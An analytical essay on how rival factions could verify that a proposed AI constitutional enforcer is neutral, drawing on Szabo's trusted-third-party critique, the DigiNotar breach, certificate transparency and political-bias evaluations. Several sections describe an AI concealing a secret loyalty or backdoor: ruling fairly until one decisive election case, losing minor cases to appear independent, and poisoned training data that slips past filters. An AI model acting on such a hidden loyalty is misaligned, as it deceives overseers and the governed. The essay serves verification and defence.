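# How the governed could verify that an AI constitutional enforcer is neutral

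## The proposed enforcer and the claims its subjects would need to check

An AI constitutional enforcer is an AI system with the authority and the means to apply a constitution's rules to those who govern and to the groups competing to govern. Nobody has built one. Judges, legislators and soldiers do this work now, and they all have their own loyalties, which is part of why some writers on the long-term effects of AI would like to give the job to a machine that rival groups design together. Such a machine could settle disputes that the rivals do not trust each other to settle, but it could also secretly serve one of them. The people living under its rulings would need a way to find out whether it did.

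The proposal takes up a few sentences of *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long paper that mostly argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It suggests how groups that disagree about values might build such an institution together. The groups could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goals embody it, and then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The paper calls this speculative, but says that if it worked, it "could provide a solution to commitment problems".

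A commitment problem arises when every party would gain from an agreement, but at least one of them will later have the power and a motive to break it, so the others cannot safely rely on its promise. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with disarmament. Two neighbouring countries would both be richer if neither paid for an army. But a country that disarms must rely on its neighbour's promise not to attack, which the neighbour can break at will, so both keep their armies. The essay draws on the political scientists Fearon and Powell to explain many wars in the same way. There is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, but they fight partly because neither can bind itself to keep it. Even in peacetime, a lack of commitment leads to arms races, constant monitoring and missed trades, according to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar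 AI scenarios*.

Within a country, the state usually enforces agreements. People sign contracts because a court will punish whoever breaks them. A constitution is harder to enforce because it binds the state itself, and the faction most tempted to break it often commands the police. Some constitutional bargains survive anyway. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on why well-meaning rulers are no substitute for institutions, describes the English settlement of 1688–89, after which the Crown could not make major changes to taxes or to the terms of its loans without Parliament's assent. Parliament funded the state in return and could credibly threaten to remove the king, so both sides had reason to keep the bargain. But such an arrangement lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. If one side expects to become much stronger than the other, it loses its reasons to comply, and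 an enforcer that neither side controls starts to look attractive.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the steps in more detail. Whoever holds power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI then either runs the country outright or acts as the authority that police and military AIs consult when a rule is unclear. Its makers store copies of it in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems still have the same goals. The essay argues that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, but they would also need a verifiable agreement that all the law-enforcement and military AIs on both sides are aligned with the treaty. According to the essay, this should be possible in principle once interpretability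 (methods for working out what a model represents and computes from its internal activity) has advanced far enough.

That extra requirement is a large one, and the passage in *AGI and Lock-in* does not say how the parties would meet it. Elsewhere in the paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and they hope that testing it in simulated situations and reading its internal reasoning will help. These tools are for a builder checking its own system, whereas rivals must also consider that one of the builders may have sabotaged it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* imagines advanced AI as a "mutually trusted arbiter", but establishing that trust is the hard part. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also concedes that a power-sharing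 deal between states would need much stronger means of enforcement than exist now.

### Blue and Green

In a simple example, two factions, Blue and Green, share a constitution. A faction here is an organised group among the governed whose interests conflict with those of another such group. The constitution lets the faction in office issue an emergency decree only if there is an invasion or a natural disaster. The decree can last at most thirty days and cannot postpone an election.

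Suppose two factions, Blue and Green, compete for power, and Blue is in office. Green fears that Blue will declare an emergency the week before an election it expects to lose. Blue can promise not to, but it commands the police, so little would hold it to that promise. Blue fears that Green would do the same once in office. The factions therefore install an AI enforcer, which receives every decree with the evidence for the emergency and rules the decree lawful or unlawful. The treasury's payment system and the police's command system will not carry out a decree without the enforcer's approval, so the enforcer can block a decree as well as rule it unlawful.

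The proposed enforcer has a much more modest role than an AGI that runs a country, but a single ruling can still decide who governs. The enforcer could rule fairly on two hundred decrees about floods and then cheat on that one, and its record until then would look excellent.

### How developers make and run a model, and where someone could tamper with it

With present technology, the enforcer would be a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and that a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake so that it does better; programmers do not set them individually. The result is a file of perhaps many billions of numbers, which would contain no readable instruction to favour Blue even if the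 model did so.

Developers begin by gathering an enormous amount of text from across the internet, which they then clean and filter. Anyone who can publish on the internet can try to slip something into this data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained, and that the text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). An outside attacker lacks control over the result, however, because the filters may remove the documents, and any that remain may not have the intended effect.

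The developer then runs the first and largest stage of training, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If Blue and Green could not afford that, as may well be the case, they would start from a model that an outside company had already made, and would depend on that company's honesty. The computer scientist Nick Szabo called trusted third parties of this kind security holes.

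Pre-training yields a general model with no special knowledge of this constitution. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. Blue and Green's constitution would enter the model at this stage, probably as the text itself plus many worked rulings. This is also where an insider could do the most damage. Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs access to the company. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker with that access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. In one experiment they describe, Phantom Transfer, an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and what it would produce, and still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. They are particularly worried about executives, because a chief executive can often override security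 controls and can usually give a business reason for wanting unusual access.

A trained model does nothing until someone builds a system around it. That system includes a system prompt, the standing instructions the operator gives the model before it receives a case. The operator can change the prompt without retraining the model. The system may also include filters that block certain inputs or outputs. In the Blue and Green case, it includes the software that carries evidence to the model and the ruling to the treasury. Somebody who could not change the weights might still influence a ruling by adding a sentence to the prompt or withholding the satellite photographs that show there is no flood.

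The computers that serve the model load a copy of the weights and run each case through it, and whoever controls them could load a different copy. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack, in which the attacker trains a corrupt version separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They think the most promising defence is to compute a short fingerprint of the weights at each stage and check that it still matches. Even honest operators replace models, since developers routinely fine-tune a system after release to fix faults and keep it current. The model that the factions approved in January may therefore no longer be running by June.

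Blue and Green would be poorly placed to check any of these claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally.

### Four ways the enforcer could fail

The simplest failure is open bias, a consistent lean that anyone can detect by asking the model enough questions. For example, the enforcer might accept little evidence from Blue but demand much more from Green. Nothing conceals the bias, even if nobody admits to it, and it may be unintended, since a model can pick up a lean from its training text. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. They add that people disagree about what neutral would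 look like, which makes the bias easier to notice than to correct.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests that someone has deliberately put into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines the term in much the same way and calls the favoured actor the principal. The secrecy matters as much as the loyalty, because customers and regulators have no chance to object to a loyalty designed to escape their notice. If a company instead published a rule that its model must side with the company, they could read the rule and object.

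Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which secret loyalties differ. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, which ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to every situation, with the model assessing each one itself. The second is how widely the model acts on it, which ranges from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. A model with a narrow loyalty to Blue might approve any decree whose preamble contains a certain odd phrase, and otherwise not favour Blue. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help Blue in every case. It might rule against Blue on small matters to build a reputation for independence, and save its help for a disputed election. A loyalty can also be narrow in one dimension and broad in the other. For example, a code phrase could activate the loyalty,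 after which the model would use its own judgment about what to do.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation occurs. A secret loyalty can also be a backdoor, as in the example with the odd phrase, because "backdoor" describes how a behaviour stays hidden and "secret loyalty" describes whom it serves. Some backdoors involve no loyalty, such as one that makes the enforcer approve every decree after a certain date, whoever issued it. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes the two by what the attacker specifies. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas with a broad secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out when and how to serve it. An auditor could therefore spend a very long time searching for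 a suspicious phrase that does not exist.

The same essay argues that installing a broad loyalty probably takes more poisoned data than installing a simple trigger, since the model has to carry the goal into situations its training never covered. A commenter objected that a capable model already knows what a well-known political party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so training has little left to teach it. The author agreed that the model would know these things but maintained that it is difficult to make it pursue the party's interests through training data alone. Both treat this as a question for experiment. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they were writing about lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for a hidden principal, but expected that this could change in the near future. An enforcer meant to last for decades would have to be safe against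 models capable of such scheming.

The last failure is an unauthorised change to a sound enforcer after the factions have approved it. Something similar happened to Grok, the widely used chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and it began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident that February.

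Whoever edited Grok's prompt left the model's weights unchanged, so examining the weights would have given an auditor no warning. xAI responded by publishing its prompts for public review. That is an improvement, but the public still cannot tell from the published prompts whether xAI's servers load them.

### What each faction would have to confirm

Before Green could reasonably accept a ruling that kept Blue in power, it would need to be satisfied of five things.

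1. The rules in the model are the ones the factions agreed.
2. Training put nothing else into the model.
3. The model in service is the one they approved.
4. Its rulings treat Blue and Green alike.
5. Blue can confirm all of this too.

Agreeing on the rules means agreeing on both the text of the constitution, which both factions can read, and the worked rulings the model also learns from. These rulings settle what the text leaves vague, such as whether a river that might flood next week counts as a natural disaster. A faction that lost that argument in negotiations could still get its way by choosing the rulings, without hiding anything.

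Showing that training put nothing else into the model is much harder, because it means proving a negative about billions of numbers. A thousand fair rulings are very little evidence about how the model would rule if a case contained a trigger that none of those cases did. The claim can also be false without sabotage, since developers cannot yet guarantee that a model has acquired the goal they meant to give it.

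Subjects would need to check the enforcer's identity, meaning that the model, system prompt and surrounding software in service are the ones that were approved. Cryptographic fingerprints and signatures can help verify this, but they can't show whether the approved model is loyal.

An enforcer can treat the factions alike and still rule against one more often than the other. If Blue issues ten unlawful decrees and Green issues none, a fair enforcer blocks only those ten, and Blue's supporters will see a machine that always seems to side against them. A useful test therefore has to compare like cases, such as the same decree with only the faction's name changed.

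Green has reason to care whether Blue can check the enforcer. Suppose Green has verified everything and Blue has not. Blue still suspects a trick, so it has reason to prepare to ignore or disable the enforcer the first time a ruling goes badly. Green can see this coming and prepares as well. The commitment problem then returns, even though the enforcer is honest. A check that only one faction can run, perhaps because it owns the laboratory, is therefore of little use to either.

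Verification could also go on forever, because, as *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges, every mechanism for checking an AI must itself be checked. Even a model that two rivals train together could contain subtle sabotage. The essay replies that an agreement needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative, which may be war. That seems right, and states do sign treaties they cannot fully police, but how much verification is enough depends on what a faction could lose if it is wrong. It might lose some money over a trade rule, but an emergency decree might lose it the next election and every one after that. Blue and Green may also disagree about how much is enough.

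## Why trusted third parties are called security holes

Blue and Green cannot rely on each other, so they bring in an enforcer that belongs to neither. Security engineers would call it a trusted third party, meaning an outside party whose failure or dishonesty would break the security of those who rely on it. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001), who had helped build one professionally, argues that including such a party is itself a design weakness. His argument concerns protocols, the fixed sequences of messages computers use to deal with each other securely, but most of it also applies to constitutions.

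For Szabo, a security hole is any weakness that makes people who do business together more likely to lose things they want, such as their property or the ability to find out when someone breaks a contract. Suppose a designer worries that a buyer will take the goods and not pay, and so has a trusted third party hold the money. The third party can run off with the money or go bankrupt, so the buyer and seller still face a risk, but it now comes from the third party.

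Designers who assume a trusted third party also overlook the cost of creating one. An organisation that people can safely rely on needs vetted staff, locked rooms, auditors and lawyers. None of these appear in the protocol, so the designer never compares their cost with the cost of doing without the third party.

Szabo claims that this hidden cost is usually the largest in the system. Software costs almost nothing to copy and computing gets cheaper every year, but employing careful people remains expensive. His main example is Verisign, an early company that vouched for websites. It charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the cryptographic software cost a few dollars per user.

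He concludes that designers should begin by listing every third party the design assumes, writing down what each is expected to do, and estimating what that will cost and what could go wrong. They should design the protocol only after that, and they should accept a slower or clumsier one if it reduces a third party's power or removes it altogether.

The premise about cost is the weakest of these. Verisign's price is poor evidence of its costs because, as Szabo himself says, a third party that everybody must use decides who can take part, and a company in that position can overcharge. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has since issued certificates for free. But the argument depends less on this premise than Szabo suggests, because a free authority can betray its users just as badly as an expensive one.

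### Trusted and trustworthy

The word "trusted" is a compliment in ordinary speech but closer to a warning in computer security. A component is trusted if it can break your security, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it won't. A patient under anaesthetic trusts the surgeon in the first sense, whether or not the surgeon is any good.

Szabo recommends replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a substitution he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. "Green trusts the enforcer" then becomes "Green is vulnerable to the enforcer", which is true from the day the factions install it, whatever Green thinks of it. Szabo admits that the substitution fails for well-informed trust. Someone who trusts a piece of armour because it has stopped bullets in many tests means nearly the opposite of "I am vulnerable to it". Verification is supposed to give the factions well-informed trust.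 It can give them reasons to think that the enforcer won't take advantage of them, though they remain just as vulnerable to it.

### DigiNotar

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. That computer sends a certificate, a file that ties the bank's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file, and the browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If the signature is valid, the browser opens an encrypted connection. The browser cannot check whether the authority properly verified who requested the certificate.

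In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Any of them could vouch for any website, so an attacker who took over the most careless one could impersonate Google or a bank that had never dealt with that authority.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that began as a collaboration of notaries, was one of the 600. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in there, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the history. An intruder got into the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed the problem on 19 July, when a routine test that had been out of order began working again. They revoked the false certificates they could find, and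 by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem.

They had missed one certificate that covered Google's sites. For weeks, somebody used it to intercept connections to Google that people thought were private. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though addresses are only a rough guide to the number of people. The interception came to light on 28 August, after a Gmail user posted on a help forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites.

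Few of those people can have heard of DigiNotar, let alone chosen it. Their browser makers had put it on the list. ENISA points out that even users with a lot to lose, such as political activists, could not switch to a more careful authority, so websites had little incentive to pick one.

An independent auditor examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard, and the company's website displayed a report that it complied. Yet Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found a weak password and no antivirus software on the servers it examined. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not establish the full damage, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, where the logs were generally kept. Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain that someone had tampered with the logs, so the absence of a suspicious entry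 proved nothing. If Blue ran the enforcer's computers and also kept its logs, Green would be in the same position as those investigators.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, browser makers dropped it from their lists, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Dropping DigiNotar was painful for Dutch websites, but it was possible because the company was small. Comodo, an authority with about a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack that March, and ENISA thought that authorities of that size might be too large to fail. An AI constitutional enforcer would be even harder to drop, because no emergency payment could go out without its approval and there would be no other enforcer to switch to.

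### Public certificate logs

The DigiNotar attack prompted engineers to build public logs of certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how they work. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks one, which pushes authorities to log everything they issue. The log's cryptographic structure lets anyone verify that a later version still contains every entry of an earlier one, so the log's operator can't delete a certificate without detection. Google can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

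People can use logs to detect false certificates, but only if somebody checks them, and the logs don't prevent false certificates from being issued. The internet company Cloudflare runs one of these logs and sells a service that warns customers about false certificates. But between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission, and Cloudflare didn't notice. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Cloudflare's monitoring did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and that the company had left alerts off for some of its domains because it had so many certificates to watch. When outsiders reported the problem, staff misfiled the first two reports. Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign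 that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses such certificates doesn't require them to be logged, so a malicious authority could have left them out.

The log operators are third parties too. The first version of the IETF standard, *Certificate Transparency*, described the logs as "untrusted", meaning that users would not have to rely on the operators' honesty. But a dishonest operator could show one copy of the log to Google and a different one to a browser in Iran, and each copy would look consistent. In the later version, Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat every log as a trusted third party until engineers close this gap.

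That sounds like a defeat for Szabo's approach, but I don't think it is one.

Before the logs existed, one dishonest or careless certificate authority was enough to fool a user without anyone finding out. Many browsers now require proof that a certificate is in at least two logs, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to corrupt both an authority and the logs. A similar log could hold fingerprints of approved AI models, but it would have the same weak points.

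### Replacing the third party with a joint computation

Participants can sometimes do without a third party. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) describes the ideal neutral party as a god who is on everybody's side. Each participant sends the god a private input, and the god works out the result, returns it and reveals nothing else. Secure multi-party computation can replace this god by letting the participants run the calculation jointly, with each learning only what follows from the result and their own input.

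Suppose Blue, Green and a third faction, Grey, keep armed guards. They want to know how many guards they have in total, but none will reveal its own number. Blue has 40, Green has 25 and Grey has 60. Each faction splits its number into three shares. It chooses two at random between 0 and 999, then picks the third so that the last three digits of the shares' sum equal its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

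| | Share held by Blue | Share held by Green | Share held by Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's 40 | 312 | 905 | 823 |
| Green's 25 | 118 | 450 | 457 |
| Grey's 60 | 700 | 209 | 151 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 130 | 564 | 431 |

Each faction then announces the bottom figure in its column. The three figures add up to 1,125, and the last three digits are the right total, 125. Green has seen only one of Blue's shares, 905, which would have been just as likely if Blue had 400 guards.

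In this example, Blue and Green can together work out Grey's number by pooling their own and subtracting them from the total, and no protocol that reveals the total can prevent this. Grey could also enter 10 instead of 60, and the total would be wrong even though the protocol added correctly. Or Grey could wait until the others have announced 130 and 564, work out the true total and then announce a wrong figure, so that only Grey knows the answer. Szabo discusses this last problem as a matter of fairness. Some protocols prevent it even when most participants cheat, but they do so by letting any single participant halt the computation. Blue could use that power to stop a ruling it expected to lose.

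Joint computation suits tasks with an exact rule, such as auctions, vote counts and comparisons of secret figures. The factions could use it to test whether their combined intelligence reports show that more than a thousand foreign soldiers have crossed the border, without revealing the reports to each other. It would help much less if armed men without uniforms had seized a border town and the factions disagreed about whether that was an "invasion". Szabo concedes that a protocol does only what its algorithm specifies, and can't replace a human third party who contributes insight or knowledge.

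When Szabo wrote that, no program could read a constitution and give a plausible opinion on it. A language model is an algorithm, so in principle Blue and Green could run one as a joint computation, with no outside operator. In practice it would be very slow. Szabo mentions protocols that needed a network message for each arithmetic step. A model with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word, so at a thousand messages a second one word would take almost four months. Cryptographers have since found far faster methods. The main difficulty is that a joint computation would guarantee only that the factions ran the agreed model correctly, and that model could still be secretly loyal to Blue.

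### How far the maxim holds

Szabo acknowledges that nobody can do without trusted third parties entirely, and says his argument therefore implies that every security protocol has holes. His maxim that trusted third parties are security holes makes more sense as a way of comparing designs than as a rule against third parties. Under that reading, replacing a complicated institution with a few simple third parties and some mathematics is an improvement.

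Institutions can also be cheaper than protocols, especially old ones. Szabo gives Visa and the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories as examples of third parties that let strangers deal with each other and that the economy depends on. In *Designing Trusted Services with Group Controls* (2000), he writes that paper-based businesses developed sophisticated ways of deciding how far to trust strangers over centuries. But he argues that such institutions are highly specialised and adapt badly to new kinds of work, while new ones are expensive to build. This favours keeping an existing constitutional court over building an AI enforcer, at least where the court still works.

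Some of his other advice depends on the stakes being low. He says designers should leave a small security hole open if the alternative is a costly third party. His example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, which does not protect users against an impostor the first time they connect. As far as he knew, nobody had ever used this gap to spy on a user. In *Smart Contracts*, an essay on building agreements into software, he also sets aside attackers who will sacrifice a great deal to do damage, such as an army, because they seldom threaten ordinary contracts. But they would threaten a constitution, because a faction that could win permanent power from one false ruling would spend heavily to find a small hole.

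The same essay treats courts and police as a fallback that good design can make less necessary but can't eliminate. Two merchants can still sue if their protocol fails, but Blue and Green have no such fallback if the enforcer fails, because the enforcer is what they would have turned to.

Where a third party can't be removed, Szabo would divide its power. His essay *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims*, in the Nakamoto Institute's collection, lists the separation of powers as a "crude but effective" protocol and cites James Madison's *Federalist* papers 47 and 48, which defend the division of government in the proposed American constitution. Businesses similarly give the warehouse, the sales desk and the receipt of payments to different people, who all report to accounting. If the warehouse reports a delivery and nobody reports a payment, accounting has reason to investigate.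 Szabo calls this the principle of required conspiracy, because nobody can commit the fraud alone.

Cryptography can enforce the principle by splitting a key among several holders so that using it requires a minimum number of them. If changing the enforcer's system prompt takes three of five keyholders, a bad change requires three of them to conspire, but any three can also block a good change by refusing to take part. If it takes both Blue and Green, neither can tamper alone, but either can veto an urgent repair.

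However, the division has to be real. DigiNotar had split its network into 24 segments and kept its certificate servers in a physically secure room. But Prins found that all those servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. Similarly, five keyholders who use the same software supplier could fail together.

### Whom Blue and Green would be trusting

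Szabo's method begins by listing the trusted parties, and the list for the enforcer is long. They are trusted in the security sense, so each could break the security of Blue, Green, or both.

| Party | What the factions rely on it to do | How it could break their security |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Train a model with no hidden aims | Put in a secret loyalty or backdoor before the factions receive it |
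| Fine-tuning team | Teach the model the agreed constitution and rulings | Add examples that favour one faction |
| Makers of software tools | Supply tools that build and run the system faithfully | Alter a tool so that it inserts a fault that nobody can see in the source code |
| Operator | Run the approved model with the approved prompt | Swap the model, edit the prompt or hold back a case |
| Chip maker | Build chips that calculate correctly and report honestly what they are running | Build chips that give false reports |
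| Auditors | Look for faults and disclose what they find | Miss a fault, hide it or sell it to a faction |
| Suppliers of evidence | Send genuine photographs and reports | Fake an invasion or conceal a real one |
| Treasury and police technicians | Make payments and orders depend on the ruling | Build a way around it |

A human court would also depend on the last two, since judges need honest evidence and officials who carry out their orders. The other six arise only because the enforcer is a machine.

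Blue and Green could reduce their exposure to some of them by sharing control of the computers instead of hiring an operator, and by each sending its own auditors. Szabo has high hopes for attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running, because it would let users check a server without relying on its operator. He acknowledges that users would still depend on the chip's manufacturer, but the manufacturer does not operate the server, so cheating would probably require help from both the manufacturer and the operator.

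The need to trust the original developer is much harder to eliminate. Split keys and rival auditors can stop people from changing the model later, but they don't remove a loyalty already in the weights when the factions received them.

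## What neutrality means and how open bias is measured

Before Blue and Green send auditors to examine the enforcer, they have to tell the auditors what to look for, because "neutral" can mean at least four things.

- **Fidelity:** each ruling follows from the text and the worked rulings that the factions agreed.
- **Symmetry:** the ruling stays the same if Blue and Green change places in an otherwise identical dispute.
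- **Equal effects:** the rulings as a whole cost both factions about the same, for example because the enforcer blocks the same share of each one's decrees.
- **No secret loyalty:** nobody has trained the enforcer to serve one faction without telling the other.

### Where the meanings conflict

Suppose the constitution lets the government spend relief money without a vote after a flood, but not after a drought. Blue's voters live along the rivers and Green's live on a dry plateau, so the rule favours Blue, though Green may have accepted it in exchange for something else. An enforcer that applies the rule is faithful. It is also symmetrical, because a Green government could spend flood money too. But the effects are unequal, and the enforcer could equalise them only by disobeying the constitution. The enforcer has no secret loyalty, since Green can read the rule and object to it. If somebody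 had secretly trained it to correct the imbalance, it would be secretly loyal to Green, even if the outcome seemed fairer.

A rule can also name a faction. If the constitution reserves the chair of the election commission for a member of Blue, a faithful enforcer will accept a Blue chair and reject a Green one. A tester who swapped the names only in the dispute would wrongly record this as bias, so the names have to be swapped in the constitution as well.

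Symmetry is more useful where honest judges disagree. For example, fidelity to the text doesn't settle whether the river that might flood next week is a "natural disaster", because both readings fit. The enforcer should still use the same reading for Blue and Green. But this doesn't rule out bias. If people who live near rivers tend to support Blue, a model loyal to Blue could choose the reading that helps them and apply it consistently to everyone.

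Relying on models may also hide that a clause has two reasonable readings. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, two examiners took one view and the third took another, both coherent. But 22 of the 26 models took the majority's view or one close to it. If Blue and Green had consulted only the models, they might have concluded that there was one right answer, even though the examiners had split two to one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes an American judge for asking ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, because the question presupposes one correct answer.

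The remaining hard case is a faction that breaks the rules more often than the other. An enforcer that never made mistakes would rightly rule against that faction more often. Suppose, however, that the enforcer misjudges 5% of each faction's decrees. Over several years, Blue and Green each issue 100 decrees, and 30 of Blue's and 10 of Green's are unlawful. On average, the results would be as follows.

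| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful decrees blocked | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Lawful decrees blocked by mistake | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All decrees blocked | 32 | 14 |
| Share of blocked decrees that were lawful | 11% | 32% |

The enforcer made mistakes at the same rate for both factions, but each still has something to complain about. Blue was blocked more than twice as often as Green, while almost a third of Green's blocked decrees were lawful, against about a ninth of Blue's. To block equal numbers, the enforcer would have to block 18 more of Green's decrees or allow 18 more of Blue's, and most of those rulings would be wrong. As long as the factions break the rules at different rates and the enforcer sometimes blocks lawful decrees, equal error rates will produce this kind of inequality.

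### What tests can settle and what the factions must agree first

Symmetry is the easiest of the four to test, since a tester only needs to question the model. But the factions first have to agree on what a swap should change. A case about a flooded river town points to Blue even if the word "Blue" never appears, and a biased model could respond to that clue. If the tester moves the flood to the plateau to remove the clue, the case may no longer be legally equivalent, because floods are rarer there and a claim of one should require stronger evidence. Blue and Green therefore need to agree in advance on a list of facts that a ruling may depend on.

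Testing fidelity requires cases with an agreed answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests a way to get them. It reports an experiment in which people and models had to predict a hidden contract term. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was right every time, and five other models scored between 70% and 97%. Blue and Green could similarly negotiate 200 worked rulings, train the model on 150, seal the other 50, and see whether the model reaches the sealed rulings by itself. The test would be worthless if the sealed rulings leaked to the fine-tuning team, and the factions could not use it to decide a question on which they had never agreed.

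Reading the enforcer's written opinions would be a poor substitute. The legal scholar Eric Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The factions also can't avoid the disagreement by asking a model for the ordinary meaning of the words. Pruss and Allen argue that this method still depends on discretionary choices about how to infer that meaning. The factions would have to agree on those choices before they knew which disputes would come up.

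Anyone can count the decrees the enforcer blocks, but the count doesn't show whether an unequal result is a fault. If the factions want equal results in some area, such as seats on a commission, they should write a quota into the constitution. Fidelity to the constitution then includes equal results, and the enforcer doesn't have to guess how much inequality is acceptable.

Passing tests can't rule out a secret loyalty. Open bias is easier to find, and AI companies already look for it in their own models.

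### How developers measure political even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five questions for each topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One question about the Mexican border complains of "racist border militarization", and another says that the country is "being invaded". A grader checks each answer for five faults:

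- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones did.

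OpenAI wrote the questions, the grading instructions and the reference answers it used to check the grader. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. The test is in American English and excludes web search, where a model could favour one side through its choice of sources.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. Most ChatGPT questions aren't about politics, whereas nearly everything an AI constitutional enforcer ruled on would be, so a similarly low rate would be much harder for the enforcer to achieve.

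Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to a swap test. In its method, Paired Prompts, a model is given two requests for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and one for an essay in favour of a Democratic one. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 American political topics and nine kinds of task. According to the test's technical notes, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader reads both answers and judges whether one is better, the other is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

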